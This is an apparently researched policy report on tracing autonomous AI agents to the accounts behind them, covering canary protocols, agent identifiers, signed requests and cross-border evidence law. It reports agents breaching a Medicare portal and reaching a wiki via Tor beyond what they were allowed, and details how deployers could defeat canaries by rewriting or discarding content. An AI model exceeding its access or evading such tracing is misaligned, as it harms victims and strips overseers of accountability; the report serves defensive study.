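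Hu and colleagues make responsibility proportional to κ, but count a party only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If both companies could have foreseen it and nobody else was at fault, the search company would bear 0.6/1.1, or about 55%, of the responsibility and the firm 45%. If the search company could not have foreseen that anyone would delete files because of its suggestion, its share would be zero. A judge has to decide what a company should have expected, though a log can help show what it knew.

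If either of two agents would have deleted the archive without the other, κ is zero for both, and the measure fails as the ordinary test of causation does. Under Hu and colleagues' scheme, responsibility then falls to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or a compensation fund. This is little use to the woman unless such a fund exists.

The cause may also appear in the logs long before the harm. OpenClaw prompts an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, which the agent can edit. If another agent persuaded it to add a line to the checklist, the agent could delete an archive a week later without a new message from anyone. Shapira and colleagues saw agents pass unsafe practices to one another, although people prompted most of the actions in their study and the scheduled tasks often failed to run.

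Shared passwords and access keys make the logs harder to interpret. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn that agents pass instructions and credentials down chains that organisations rarely verify cryptographically. If the search agent had received the firm's credentials, the storage company's log might look the same whichever agent deleted the photos. Their paper, *Who Governs the Machine?*, describes a scheme that records each delegation as a separate, verifiable relationship. These records would show who gave the task to whom, but investigators would still need replays to estimate what difference the delegation made.

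Hu and colleagues want developers and deployers to document how their components depend on one another before anything goes wrong, and to monitor agents as they work. In their experiments, monitors predicted from the early steps of a task whether an agent would fail, and did so much better than chance. But a pattern that predicts failure does not necessarily cause it. In the web-browsing test, the pattern with the highest risk score, 0.857, was an early return to the homepage, which is more likely a sign that the agent was already lost. The paper assigns responsibility for other patterns to a tool's developer or a platform's operator, based on human judgement about whose job it was to prevent them.

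Such records cost money, and critics object that requiring them would favour large companies. Hu and colleagues reply that lack of trust holds agents back more than the cost of keeping records does. This may be true of the industry as a whole, but a small firm would pay for its own records while everyone shared the benefit of greater trust. The paper makes a similar point about testing how components work together, which it says each company would rationally spend nothing on without a legal requirement.

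## How can an agent be traced to the account that runs it?

The US company's session logs may contain both the command that deleted the woman's photos and the account that called the model. But the company has no reason to single out that session, and the storage company, which knows to the second when the photos disappeared, can't search the US company's logs. Chocron and colleagues propose linking the two companies' records with a canary, a distinctive piece of content that investigators place where the agent will read it. Other researchers and standards bodies want to give agents identifiers in advance, so that a victim can see immediately whom to ask.

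### Planting a canary

Suppose the agent is still writing to the woman and reads her answers. The protocol then has four steps:

1. The police, or another authorised body such as the storage company's abuse team, reply in her name and mention an invented complaint number, say K4X9TB.
2. They note when the agent received the reply. They send the host the number and a time window of a few minutes on either side.
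3. The host searches the input of every session that was active in that window.
4. If it finds the number, it looks up the account. It can warn the customer or suspend the account itself, or give the result to the police if the law allows.

The number reaches the host's logs because the agent's software has to pass the reply to the model before the model can respond.

A coincidental match is very unlikely. A six-character code made from 26 letters and ten digits has 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible values. If the host logged 10 million calls in the window and each contained one such random code, the expected number of false matches would be 10 million divided by 2.2 billion, or about 0.005. With a four-character code, it would be about six. The code has to be random, because one like "IMG001" could appear in thousands of unrelated sessions.

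A genuine match can still point to the wrong account. If the woman pastes the exchange into a chatbot for translation, the code will appear in her own session. A deployer who suspects a trap could forward the message to another company's customer-service bot. The police should therefore use a new code in each message. Because a code shows only what an agent read, they should also ask the host whether the matching session contains the agent's earlier messages and the deletion command.

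If the agent doesn't read replies, investigators have to guess where it will go next and leave a code there. The storage company could set up decoy albums with codes in the file names and record when anyone opens them. A wrong guess wastes time but doesn't incriminate anyone, because no agent reads the code.

Where the code is placed affects how often it gets past a filter. Chocron and colleagues had an agent attack 15 practice websites through a filter that stripped out anything resembling a tracking number. Codes in file names got through 90% of the time, compared with 24% for codes in the pages' hidden meta tags. Without a filter, the search found every code.

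The agent may have stopped by the time anyone investigates. But Chocron and colleagues also treat any sufficiently long text as a canary if the agent read it and it is unique within the search window. The woman's archive might have contained a folder called "Oma Hilde 90 Norderney", and the agent's software probably sent the list of folders to the model. If the US company still has the logs, it could search them for that name. In July 2026, the credentials stolen from Hugging Face happened to serve much the same purpose, because they turned up in both companies' investigations.

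DseWiki would have been an almost ideal place for a canary, because an administrator noticed the agents while they were still posting. The administrator could have planted a code on one page and asked OpenAI to search for it. That might have traced the agents in June rather than September, provided that OpenAI searched its internal runs as well as its customers' sessions. A canary could not have exposed the Medicare breach, because nobody in Australia knew that an agent had been there.

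### When the deployer rewrites everything

A deployer who expects canaries can have software reword every message and web page before the model sees it. An exact code won't survive this, so for evasive deployers the protocol has a second kind, the semantic canary, which is a property of the content's meaning, style or structure. In a chat it could be the writer's mood or a subject she keeps returning to. On a web page it could be a resemblance to a hobbyist's site or a government notice.

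Investigators pick a few properties at random from a long list and work them into what the agent will read. Each property is common, but the combination is much rarer. The host runs a classifier over the sessions in the window and reports any that have at least a set number of the chosen properties. The deployer may know the whole list but not which properties the investigators picked.

Suppose the list has 30 properties, the investigators pick five, and the host requires three. To escape, the deployer has to suppress at least three of the five. Software that suppresses ten of the 30 has a 19% chance of doing so, and software that suppresses 15 has a 50% chance. To be certain of success, it would have to suppress 28. These figures assume that the classifier makes no mistakes. Each suppressed property may also be something the agent needs, since an agent that can't tell whether its correspondent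 is angry will probably answer badly.

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries in computer-generated chats, on real web pages, and in sessions where an agent attacked the practice websites. In the table, "rewording" means paraphrasing by software without the list, and "targeted rewriting" means that software with the list changes each property it finds into a different one.

| Setting | Properties required | Found, no evasion | Found after rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions or pages wrongly matched |
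|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Attacks on practice websites | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Marks survive rewriting best in web pages, because a page's purpose is repeated in its headings, menus and text, and a rewrite seldom removes every trace of it. The results may somewhat overstate how well the method works, since the marked web pages and attack sessions were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more material.

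Tracing is weakest in chats. In a test with nine canaries, targeted rewriting doubled the length of the messages and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers, yet the host still found 85% of the chats. But Chocron and colleagues did not measure how much evasion damaged the messages in the five-canary test, where it cut detection to 19%. A fraudster might accept some garbled names to lower the chance of detection that far. The firm in Singapore, which only wanted product images, probably has no evasion software, so an exact code should be enough to trace its agent.

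A deployer could also discard every message or page that shows too many of the listed properties. In the stricter settings that the researchers tested, this would discard 84% of ordinary chats and 46% of ordinary web pages. A spammer with millions of targets might accept that loss, but an agent harassing one person can't ignore most of her replies.

False matches are a bigger obstacle to using semantic canaries as evidence. If a host had 100,000 chats in the window, a 1.5% error rate would produce 1,500 false matches. Using nine canaries and requiring six to match would cut this to 200, but the host would then find only 79% of marked chats. The researchers therefore describe the result as a ranked list for people to review.

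Repeating the test would shorten the list. If the errors were independent, three rounds with new canaries would leave an average of 0.3 innocent accounts out of 100,000 and still find the right account 90% of the time. The errors won't be fully independent, because someone who writes long, emotional messages will match repeatedly. In the chat experiments, each canary took one message, so the police would also have to keep the agent talking for about 15 messages.

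### What the host has to agree to

The police may not know which host to ask. With an exact code they can ask all of them, because ten hosts with 10 million calls each would produce only about 0.05 false matches in total. With semantic canaries, asking ten hosts of equal size would produce ten times as many innocent suspects as asking one. If the firm bought its access through a reseller, the reseller would have to search its records too.

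The search itself seems practical. In tests on up to 13,000 documents, the time needed to find an exact code grew in proportion to the number of documents, and a host has to search only the sessions in the window. A big host will have far more than 13,000 sessions, but it can divide the work among many machines. Semantic canaries take more computation because the host has to run a classifier on every session.

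It is less clear whether a US company would run the search for the German police. Chocron and colleagues assume that the authority already has an authenticated relationship with the host, and do not say how a foreign police force would get one. Their protocol does help across borders, because the host can act without telling the police anything about its customer. The US company could suspend the account and save the logs on the same day, while the police sought the customer's name through legal channels.

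A government could use the same procedure to find its critics. It could put a code on a page that interests exiled journalists and ask hosts which accounts' agents had read it. The protocol requires hosts to accept only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests and keep a record for auditors. It also keeps data about other customers' sessions within the host. These precautions are sensible, but a host would still have to decide which governments to trust.

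The protocol also depends on an honest host. It does not cover a host that colludes with the deployer, and in most of the 2026 incidents the deployer was its own host.

### Giving agents identifiers in advance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes IDs for AI that would work like an aircraft's tail number, which investigators use to find the aircraft's maintenance and incident records. Each ID would belong to an instance, which is roughly one chat session or one run of an agent, rather than to a model or a customer. It would combine a unique identifier with details such as the name of the company running the system, the system's safety certificates and any earlier incidents. It could also link an agent to the agent that created it, so investigators could trace hundreds of copies back to the original.

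An ID is useful as evidence only if it is hard to fake. Someone could alter it on its way to the website, invent one in a company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent tampering on the way, and digital signatures expose invented IDs. To stop someone from reusing a genuine ID, the company has to bind it to each output, much as content credentials are bound to a file.

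In the invented case, the deletion request comes from the firm's own software, so the firm itself would have to attach the ID, and it could choose not to.

Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents handle money or contact real people. They want services to keep admitting agents without IDs, perhaps with a cap on their requests. This is reasonable for an agent that reads a public web page, but a storage company could refuse to let unidentified software erase a whole archive. Such a refusal would not stop an agent that got in through a security flaw.

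### Signed requests

Websites often recognise automated visitors by their network address or by the name they give, but cloud customers share addresses and anyone can copy a name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a more reliable method, now a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The agent's software signs each request with a private key and includes a web address where the matching public key is published. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. If the signature is valid, whoever signed the request holds the private key that matches the one published at that address.

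If the address is on the Singapore firm's own website, the German police could have a name within minutes. But according to the draft, a valid signature does not show the website who operates the agent or whether its purpose is benign. A deployer could register an anonymous web address, use it for a week and abandon it. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the system for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

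A valid signature may also not prove which command the agent sent. The minimum version covers the name of the website being visited and the signer's address, but not the command. Anyone who obtained such a request could reuse its signature with a different command on the same site until the signature expired, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. The storage company's log might therefore show a validly signed deletion when the firm's agent had signed only a request to view a photo. To rule this out, the agent would also have to sign the type of request and the exact page or file, which the draft recommends but doesn't require. The storage company should also keep a copy of the public key in case the firm later removes it.

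If someone steals a signing key, the draft has no way to revoke it immediately, so the key keeps working until each website refreshes its copy of the signer's list. Short-lived signatures and a separate key for each agent limit the damage. Even so, a firm whose key signed a harmful request could plausibly claim that the key had been stolen, and a court would need other records to decide. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns of another risk, that attackers could use IDs to single out particular agents and their users.

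Some proposals would attach more information to a signature. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), another draft, describes a card on which signing agents publish details about themselves, though a deployer could enter false details. *Agent Auth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) would have the agent present a verified identity of its own alongside its user's. This would help the police more, but it would also reveal more about ordinary users. Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to a particular person, because websites could use them to track that person.

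None of this helps with an agent that shows no identifier. OpenAI's agents reached DseWiki partly through Tor, and agents that hide their network address are unlikely to sign their requests. The website can't treat a missing signature as suspicious, because most requests, including those from people, are unsigned.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with an easier problem, agents that work inside organisations. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a NIST project on these agents, including how to tie an agent's actions to the person who authorised them so that nobody can later deny the connection. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses.

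The project leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, so it does not yet cover an agent that enters a German archive uninvited. But if the firm in Singapore followed such a standard, its own records would show which employee had set the agent to work.

### From an identifier to a person

A court needs to know which person or company is behind an agent, so identifying a key is not enough. Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for a link between an AI's actions and a human principal. They compare it to the rules that require banks to check who their customers are. Even deployers who mean no harm have a reason to avoid such a link, because any agent might cause a loss. Hiding is also easy, since starting another copy of a model takes far less effort than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

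The proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and identifiable humans own. Whenever an agent acts for the company, it presents a digital certificate, and the law does not attribute an act to the company without one. This would work well for contracts, because a seller can refuse to deal with an agent that has no certificate. It works less well for harm like the deletion of the woman's photos. They are gone whether or not the law recognises the deletion, and if the agent had no certificate, she has no owner to sue.

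### Splitting the name from the agent

If every agent openly carried its owner's name, any website could record who runs which agent, and anyone who hacked the website could find out too. China has built a national system that is meant to avoid this. He and colleagues, who describe it, are insiders: the lead author's company helped to build it, and the others work for state bodies involved in it. They call the method "split-knowledge binding". For an individual, it works like this:

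1. The owner proves their identity once to the Ministry of Public Security, including with a face scan.
2. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number but no name.
3. The center links that number to the agent's key and issues the agent a credential.
4. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, the service checks the credential and keeps a record. It learns that a verified owner exists but not who it is.

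To identify an agent's owner, a legal authority orders the center to reveal the agent's reference number, then orders the ministry to reveal the name linked to that number. Only the authority sees both answers. For a company, the state's register of organisations takes the ministry's place.

The split protects owners well against businesses and thieves. A website doesn't hold the owner's name, so it can't sell or lose it, and a hacker who broke into one of the two agencies would get only half of the link. The split can't protect owners from a state that orders both agencies to cooperate. No technical safeguard prevents an improper order, the owner isn't told, and no oversight body can currently combine the two agencies' logs to look for abuse. He and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also concede that a cryptographic scheme requiring keys from several parties would resist abuse better,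 but adopting one would have meant rebuilding the national identity service.

They argue that some route to the owner is unavoidable if agents can commit fraud or break contracts, and that the choice is how to restrict it. This is convincing, but the restrictions are only as good as the courts that enforce them. They say a country should not deploy such a system unless its courts credibly constrain the authorities, but they decline to say whether China passes this test.

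Government agencies can also ask the center to block an owner's credentials, which cuts off all of the owner's agents from services that require those credentials. This is faster than waiting for websites to notice that a key is gone, and it doesn't reveal the owner's name. But it is a powerful sanction, and He and colleagues don't know whether or how a blocked owner could appeal.

Another weakness is that someone who wants to stay hidden can pay a stranger, or straw owner, to pass the face scan. Because the ministry checks identity only once, the straw owner can then register any number of agents. Repeating the scan for each agent would make this more expensive but wouldn't stop it. A straw owner is still a useful lead, since the police can ask who paid them.

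Registration is voluntary, and a service that doesn't ask for a credential has no record to trace. The paper by He and colleagues was written before the launch, which the operators had planned for the third quarter of 2026, so it contains no evidence of how often tracing works or how many people use the system.

### Who would recognise another country's identifiers?

Suppose the agent had a Chinese credential. The German storage company would first need a way to check it. The German police would then have to persuade a Chinese authority to issue orders to two agencies in turn. He et al. compare this to using a national identity card as a passport, and report that no mutual recognition agreements exist for agent identities. The EU's digital identity wallet doesn't fill the gap, because it identifies people and businesses but can't tie an agent to them.

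A country that recognises foreign credentials must also decide whose tracing requests to honour. If Germany accepted Chinese credentials, China might expect Germany to identify the owners of European agents in return. He and colleagues argue that a country with strong courts must refuse such requests unless they meet its own standards of due process. They predict that the market for agents will split between countries whose requests meet those standards and countries whose requests do not. This seems likely for identifiers that lead to a person's name, since honouring the wrong request could expose a dissident.

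Signed requests work across borders much more easily because they rely on the web addresses and security certificates that browsers everywhere already use. A website in Germany can check a signature from Singapore without a treaty, but the signature may not lead to anyone's name.

Governments could avoid some of these problems by requiring model hosts, rather than agents, to identify customers. Arbel and colleagues suggest imposing rules at chokepoints such as computing power and access to the US market. If the United States required hosts to verify their customers, a firm in Singapore would have to identify itself to the US company whatever Singapore's law said. The German police could then use a canary to find the account, which would have a verified name attached, even if the agent had shown the storage company no identification. Such a rule would also give American companies the names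 of millions of foreign customers, which other governments might not welcome.

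## How do police and prosecutors obtain evidence held abroad?

Even if the US company finds the firm's account in its session logs, the German police still need the customer's name and, for a trial, the log itself. A German court can't send officers to California to collect them. The traditional route is mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another to gather evidence for a criminal case. Because it is slow, governments have spent 25 years adding faster routes. They created these with email and cloud storage in mind, so it is often unclear whether they cover an AI company's records.

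### A request from Germany to the United States

A request for the session log would go through six stages:

1. The German prosecutor describes the deletion, names the offence, and explains which records are needed and why the US company should have them. A translator puts the request into English.
2. The Federal Office of Justice in Bonn checks the request and sends it to the US Department of Justice.
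3. The department's Office of International Affairs checks it against the treaty between the two countries and against American law. If the facts are too thin, it asks Germany for more.
4. A US government lawyer applies to a federal judge for an order or a search warrant.
5. The company's lawyers review the order, and its staff find the records and hand them over.
6. The American authorities check the records and send them back through the same offices.

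In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama reported that the United States took about ten months on average to answer requests for internet records. The European Commission was still using that figure in 2018. A Council of Europe committee found in 2014 that six to 24 months was normal. These figures are old, but delays were still a problem in 2023, when the EU adopted *European Production Orders and European Preservation Orders for electronic evidence* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2023). Its preamble says that judicial cooperation often takes so long that leads disappear.

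A US prosecutor can usually get a customer's name and payment details with a subpoena. A model's inputs and outputs are more like the contents of an email, for which prosecutors normally need a search warrant. A judge will issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to believe the records contain evidence of a crime. The warrant must also specify what the company should search.

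This is awkward if the police don't know which account they want, because they would be asking the company to search every customer's sessions for a folder called "Oma Hilde 90 Norderney" and name any customer who had one. American courts have disagreed about similar "reverse" searches, in which police gave Google a search term or a location and asked which users matched it. A unique folder name and a window of a few minutes would make this search much narrower than most, so the German prosecutor should include both in the request.

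A warrant also requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Under section 3512 of title 18 of the US Code, a judge can issue a search warrant for a foreign authority only if the same conduct could bring more than a year in prison under US federal or state law. Deleting one woman's photos might not meet this test under the federal hacking statute, which treats many cases with losses below $5,000 as minor offences. But it could meet the test under California law, where knowingly deleting someone's data without permission can bring up to three years in prison.

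### Saving the logs first

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty from 2001, lets one state ask another to preserve data before sending a full request for it. Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party in May 2026, according to the CADE Project's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). Germany and the United States are parties, and each party runs a 24-hour contact point. In this case, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office would contact the US Department of Justice, which would send the company a preservation request.

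The company then has to keep the data for at least 60 days, but doesn't give the police anything yet. If the formal request for assistance arrives in that time, the company must keep the data until the United States has decided on that request. American law lets the department ask for the data to be kept for 90 days, and then for another 90.

Preservation requests have two big advantages in AI cases. The convention's preservation rules apply to anyone who holds the data, so it doesn't matter whether a model host counts as a communications provider. In cases of hacking or data deletion, a state also can't refuse to preserve data on the ground that the conduct may not be a crime under its own law. It can settle that question after the data is preserved.

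The request still has to specify the data. If the police ask the company to keep every session from the hour of the deletion, it might have to store millions of strangers' conversations. It would be better for the company to search for the folder name immediately and save only the matching sessions. The convention may also help if the matching account belongs to a reseller in another country, because a state that finds that a communication passed through a foreign provider has to identify that provider quickly.

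Singapore hasn't joined the convention, so Germany can't use this procedure to protect the firm's own logs. It could ask through Interpol for the logs to be kept, but Interpol can't force a company to keep anything.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually close this gap. It has similar rules on preservation and contact points, and any UN member can join. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it, so the German police can't use it yet. The United States was not among the first signatories. Human rights groups object that governments could use the treaty to seek electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, which in some countries includes criticising the government. The treaty allows a state to refuse a request if the conduct isn't a crime under its own law, but doesn't require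 it to refuse.

### Asking the company directly

The German police can also ask the US company directly for the customer's name. US law allows providers to voluntarily give foreign police information about a customer, but generally forbids them to disclose the contents of communications. *Cross-border access to electronic evidence in criminal matters* (Sachoulidou, 2024) describes how this practice grew into an informal channel alongside mutual legal assistance.

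The police may need only the name at first, since it would lead them to Singapore. But the company would have to search its customers' text to find the right account, and an answer such as "this account read your folder name" would reveal some of what a session contained. A cautious company might therefore save the log, suspend the account and insist on a warrant before it names anyone.

The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention would turn such requests into orders. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists its main tools, including faster assistance in emergencies and direct cooperation with foreign service providers to get subscriber information. A company would normally have 30 days to respond to an order for a customer's name, after which the police could ask the company's government to enforce it.

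Germany and the United States have signed the protocol, but neither has ratified it. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect and has four, including Costa Rica's in April 2026, which is reported in the CADE Project's *Costa Rica ratifies Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. A fifth ratification from another country wouldn't help the woman, because an order from Germany would bind the US company only if both Germany and the United States had joined.

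States that join the protocol can also attach conditions. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists those set by Hungary and Costa Rica in its entry *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. Both require a prosecutor, a court or another independent authority to issue or supervise a direct order, and both want their own prosecutors to be notified at the same time as the company. These conditions are reasonable protections against police who want to unmask a critic, but each adds a little work.

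### CLOUD Act agreements

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lifts the ban on disclosing the contents of communications to countries that have a special agreement with the United States. Police in such a country can send an order under their own law directly to an American provider. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. Germany has no such agreement, although the EU opened talks on behalf of its members in 2019.

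The agreements cover companies that let the public communicate, or store or process data, through a computer system. A model host fits this description because its customers pay it to process their data. But the crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the order can't target an American or anyone in the United States. If Germany had such an agreement, an order could target the firm in Singapore. Prosecutors would need to base it on an offence such as getting past security to reach someone's data, which carries up to three years in Germany, because deleting data carries only up to two.

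The Australian agreement would have been of little use in the Medicare case, because the offence that lawyers have discussed, unauthorised access to restricted data, carries a maximum of two years in prison in Australia, and because the target would have been OpenAI, an American company.

### The EU's ten-day orders

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/1543* (2023). It lets a judge or prosecutor in one member state send an order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another, wherever the data is stored. A US company that offers a covered service in the EU must appoint someone to receive these orders. If it chose its Dublin office, a German prosecutor would send the order there.

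According to *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*, the EU's official summary on EUR-Lex, a company that receives a production order must save the requested data without delay and hand it over within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to someone's life. The eight-hour deadline wouldn't apply to deleted photos. A separate preservation order protects data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to 2% of their worldwide turnover.

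These rules are ideal for the woman's case if a model host counts as a "service provider". The regulation's preamble can be read either way. It covers services that process data on a user's behalf and defines processing as creating or manipulating data with computing power, which describes running a language model well. But it excludes services where storing data isn't an essential part of what the user gets, and services that let users communicate only with the provider.

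A chatbot that saves a customer's conversations and files has a good chance of being covered by the regulation. A bare API, such as the one the firm uses, is much less likely to be covered, because the host keeps the logs to detect abuse and the customer may never see them. The regulation has applied for less than four months, so courts have had little time to settle the question.

The regulation is also limited to data about services offered in the EU, and its preamble refers to services offered "to the user in the Union". The US company may sell the same API in Berlin and Singapore, but its customer in this case is in Singapore, so the company could plausibly argue that the order doesn't cover that customer's logs.

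Even if the regulation applies, the US company could object that American law forbids it to disclose the text. A German court would then have to weigh the conflict. Investigators are therefore more likely to obtain the customer's name than the session log under the regulation.

The police may find it easier to get evidence from the cloud provider whose network address appears in the storage company's log. Cloud storage clearly falls within the regulation, and prosecutors can order a provider to identify a user whatever the offence. If the agent ran on a rented server, the provider could name the firm in ten days, even if nobody had identified the model. The cloud provider could raise the same objection about customers outside the EU, but it couldn't deny being a service provider.

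### Do a developer's own test logs count?

The rules on customer data don't fit the logs in the OpenAI cases, because those logs were records of the company's own tests and didn't belong to a customer. An order for subscriber information would produce nothing, since the tests had no subscriber. The CLOUD Act agreements cover data that a company holds as a provider to the public, and the EU regulation covers services offered to users, so neither applies when a developer runs an agent in its own laboratory.

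Police can use mutual legal assistance to get a suspected company's own records, since a court can order any company to produce its documents. This may be easier than getting a customer's log, because the rules that protect customers' communications don't apply and an American company can't refuse on the grounds that the documents would incriminate it. But police would have to use this route, which is the slowest, and the company would search its own logs for the evidence.

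Australia didn't have to test any of these procedures because, according to Information Age, OpenAI offered "supporting evidence" in the email that disclosed the breach. This was convenient, but it let OpenAI choose which evidence to offer.

| Route | Status | Customer's logs at a model host | Developer's own test logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | In use | Yes | Yes |
| Budapest preservation request | In force, 82 parties | Yes, but only preserves them | Yes, but only preserves them |
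| Second Additional Protocol | One ratification short | Mainly the customer's name | Probably not |
| CLOUD Act agreement | None for Germany | Probably | Probably not |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Applies since August 2026 | Doubtful for an API | Probably not |
| UN cybercrime convention | Needs 40 ratifications | Yes, once in force | Yes, once in force |

### What if nobody meant to do it?

All these routes depend on a criminal case, and hacking offences usually require a person to have acted deliberately. The American hacking statute punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Singapore's Computer Misuse Act generally requires the person to have known that the access or change was unauthorised. The Budapest Convention also defines hacking and data deletion as intentional acts.

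If the firm in Singapore told its agent to collect product images and had no idea that the agent would enter a private archive, there may be no crime in Germany, and so no basis for an EU order or a request to the United States. If Germany sent a request anyway, the American authorities could reply that an accident isn't a crime under their law either.

German law adds another obstacle because it holds that only human beings can commit crimes. A company can receive an administrative fine, but to convict anyone, prosecutors would have to find an employee who wanted the deletion or knowingly accepted the risk. An employee who had seen the agent break into other archives and let it carry on might meet that test, but one who merely forgot to restrict its access probably would not.

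The problem is less serious at the start of an investigation. When the woman makes her complaint, the police know only that someone got into a protected archive, deleted it and sent her messages, which looks very much like a crime. They don't have to prove intent to open a case or ask for the logs to be preserved. The request should mention that an AI agent may have been involved, but it can explain that the police need the logs to find out what the firm told the agent to do.

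This makes it easier to get help abroad while the culprit is unknown than after a company has admitted responsibility and called the incident an accident. A firm that comes forward early with a plausible explanation might stop the criminal investigation before anyone checks it against the host's log.

Writing about the Medicare breach in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert argues that a hostile act may now occur without a human decision behind it. There is no suggestion that OpenAI or the US government ordered the intrusion. Alpert mainly worries that a government might mistake such an accident for an attack by another state. But even a prosecutor who correctly recognises the accident may have no crime to charge.

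### The case for prosecuting OpenAI

When Prime Minister Albanese announced the breach in September, he said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Several experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales calls OpenAI's security "woeful" and argues that the company could easily have stopped the hacks, for instance by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Dana McKay of RMIT University warns that leaving the hack unchallenged would set a bad precedent. She also finds it disingenuous to call the agent "misaligned", since developers build these models to overcome obstacles.

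In the same article, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that a prosecution would be difficult because an AI agent can't legally have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the required state of mind, even though the agent did something its operator hadn't directed or foreseen.

Hattie seems right about the existing law. Walsh's argument shows that OpenAI was careless, and McKay's suggests that it should have expected trouble, but neither shows that anyone at the company intended the agent to enter the Medicare portal. Australian law allows a court to attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, which might help the prosecution. But the prosecution would normally still need to show that an employee, officer or legal agent of the company carried out the act, and a language model is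 none of these.

The government and OpenAI could also dispute whether the data was "restricted". According to OpenAI's email, the model sent instructions through the portal's public interface and needed no private account or password. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. The government could argue that the public interface was itself a barrier, since ordinary visitors couldn't see those files. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the portal let the instructions through.

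In November, ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relays a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach. Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

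### A crime of failing to prevent harm

The government accepted all 18 recommendations from its review. One is that officials consider making it an offence for a company to develop a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Another option is to attach criminal penalties to the worst breaches of AI regulations. The government has agreed only that its departments should explore these ideas, so it hasn't committed to either offence.

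Australia already has a similar offence for bribery. Since September 2024, a company has been liable if an employee or other associate bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. But that law applies only if a person has committed bribery. The proposed AI offence would replace the underlying crime with "harmful conduct" by a model, so prosecutors wouldn't need to find a guilty person.

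The argument for this is that companies shouldn't escape responsibility by delegating risky work to software. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". A developer knows more than a potential victim about what its models can do, and is usually better able to restrict them. The offence would also let prosecutors focus on questions they can answer from documents, such as whether the company limited internet access or ignored an alert.

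The offence might not satisfy its strongest supporters. Bot Mutiny quotes Walsh as saying that AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", which is why he wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. As described, the offence applies to the company, and a court can't imprison a company. A conviction might damage its reputation or its chances of winning government contracts, but the main penalty would probably be another fine.

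The strongest objection to the new offence is that the threat of prosecution could discourage companies from looking for and reporting incidents. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI disclosed it. The review also proposed mandatory reporting and possible legal protections for companies that disclose incidents. These protections might encourage honesty, but if they keep prosecutors from using a company's report, the offence could be hard to prove when only the company can see what happened.

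"Reasonable steps" is also a vague standard for a technology whose behavior regularly surprises its developers. Australia could make it more precise through the safety standards it announced in November, which would require security controls and outside assessment of models (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation.

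The offence would also apply only to the developer. In the invented case, the US company could face charges because a customer used its model carelessly, while the firm that gave the agent internet access could not be charged. The developer of an open-weight model might be liable for what strangers do after removing its safeguards. It would make more sense to require whoever controls a particular risk, including deployers, to take reasonable steps against it.

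A new Australian offence wouldn't solve the problem of getting evidence from abroad either. An American judge could issue a search warrant for a customer's sessions on Australia's behalf only if the conduct were a crime in both countries, and the United States has no general offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Australia might still get a developer's own test logs, since a court can order a company to produce its records without issuing a search warrant. For customers' text, the new offence would work properly only if other countries adopted a similar one.

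### How long would the woman's case take?

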